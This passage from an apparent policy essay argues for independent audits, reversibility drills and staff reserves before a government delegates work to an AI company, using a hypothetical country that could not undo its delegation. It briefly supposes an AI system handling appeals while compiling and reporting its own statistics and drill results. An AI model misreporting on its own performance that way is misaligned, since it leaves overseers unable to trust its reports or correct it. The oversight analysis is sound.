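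That is good evidence for Sahoo's worry, but abolishing the appeals would have left even the people who won with nothing. It would be better to keep the right to appeal but stop treating its existence as evidence that it works. The government should publish how often appeals succeed, how long they take and whether the rule changes afterwards. It should also have to pass a drill before it delegates anything more, so that permission to delegate depends on what officials have shown they can do.

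This reply holds only if someone independent does the counting. If the same AI system handles the appeals, compiles the statistics and reports on the drills, Sahoo's objection still applies.

### What would have saved the invented country

If the officials left at a steady rate, the country still had 40,400 at the end of year 1, compared with 2,000 when it tried to rescind in year 6.

| Measure | When it would have mattered | Effect on the outcome |
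|---|---|---|
| A right to leave at any time | Year 6 | Small. The country need not prove the lie, but still has only 2,000 officials |
| A two-year cooling-off period without a drill | Year 2 | None, because nobody yet knew of the lie |
| A full drill in year 1 | Year 1 | Large. The lie comes out while 40,400 officials remain |
| An interim injunction | Year 4 | Moderate. It saves the records and control rooms, but not the staff |
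| A minimum reserve of 5,000 | Year 6 | Moderate. Full staffing takes about five years instead of seven |
| A vote on renewal, with no fallback | Year 5 | None, or harmful |

The last row describes what happened. Parliament had no tolerable way to refuse, and its renewal probably counted as affirmation. The vote would have been worth having if a drill had come before it and the contract had required the company to stay on for a transition.

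The drill is also among the cheapest of these measures, but one reason a government might not hold one voluntarily is that it could fail. Ministers who had just announced a successful modernisation would then have to admit that they could not undo it, and the company would prefer that they not find out. A law that required the drill and assigned it to an auditor who answered to parliament would prevent either ministers or the company from deciding whether to hold it.
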